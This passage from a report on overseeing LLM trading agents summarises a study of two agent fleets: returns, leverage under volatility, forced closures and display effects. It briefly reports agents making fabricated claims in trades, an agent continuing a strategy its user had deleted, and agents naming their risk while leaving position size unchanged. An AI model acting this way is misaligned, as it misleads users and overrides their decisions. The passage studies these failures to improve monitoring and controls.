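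Pinning and retesting solve different problems, so a firm should do both. Staff can run a small check for model changes every day, replay stored decisions every week, and repeat the full scenario tests every quarter and after any material change. For models whose word probabilities aren't available, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* could supply the daily check. It has been demonstrated on 131 hosted models from 34 providers.

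### Six months of two fleets

Barton and colleagues provide the largest available record of LLM agents trading under working conditions. They work for DX Research Group, which built both fleets they studied.

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505, each with a user's money | 500–599 in total, about 100 active at a time |
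| Market | 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes) | About 100 perpetual futures, which are crypto contracts with no expiry date |
| Money | Real | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000 |
| Language model | One Qwen model throughout | Several, but mainly one newer Qwen model |
| Activity | 7.5 million model calls, about 300,000 blockchain actions | 231,638 decision rounds, 14,596 fills |

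Neither fleet showed any skill at predicting prices. Only 16.2% of the DX Terminal Pro accounts finished in profit, in a market that charged 2.3% per trade. Over four days in August, DXAP agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well the average human trader did.

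Agents' settings often mattered more than their reasoning. DXAP agents could use leverage to hold positions larger than the money behind them. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the market had been. The most volatile group had 5.7 times the volatility of the calmest, but median leverage was 5x in every group. Heavy losses forced 0.7% of positions to close in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile. Most of this trading was simulated, and the real exchange's stricter rules would probably have forced more closures.

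Most of these forced closures came from agents that followed price trends and had their trading frequency set to the maximum. These agents held about 11% of positions but had 128 of the 205 forced closures, a rate of roughly 18%. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had none in 411 positions. A trigger based on the fleet's average rate of 3.2% would have hidden this difference, so firms should monitor each configuration separately.

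Written instructions did not fix the problem. The researchers told agents to state how far the price could move before a forced closure. Agents did so in 45% of the rounds in which they opened a position, but still chose positions of the same size. Firms should put limits on position size in the order software, where the agent can't override them.

Even a change to how information is displayed can be material. DXAP agents saw a list of the three assets with the largest price gains. They chose the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, although the two were otherwise similar. Lengthening the list from three assets to five would probably change what the agents bought, even though a developer might consider the edit cosmetic.

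A firm could have found some of these problems before release with offline tests that vary the volatility or the length of a list and keep everything else the same. Others depended on live services, accumulated history or large numbers of users. The quota error that left positions without exit orders came from the live system, and only an agent with a history could keep following a strategy its user had deleted. On 1 March, 1,544 of DX Terminal Pro's 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour, which no test of a single agent could have revealed.

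Live records also showed behaviour changing even though the model stayed the same. In DX Terminal Pro, the share of trades involving fabricated claims fell from 13.3% to 6.1% over three weeks, so a test in the first week would have given a poor estimate of the rate in the third.

Barton and colleagues tested three leading models on replays of the same 416 saved situations from live trading. They found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions, although one model cost about 25 times as much to run as another. They do not treat the replays as evidence of live profit, since every situation was frozen.

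The findings may not fully apply to an agent that buys large US shares without leverage. Barton and colleagues also analysed their own company's products, although they reported heavy losses and retracted three of their earlier claims. Their warning that positions opened on the same day face the same market applies to any pilot. In their data, treating such positions as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. If the same held for the invented pilot, its 2,400 orders would provide only as much evidence as about 380 independent ones.
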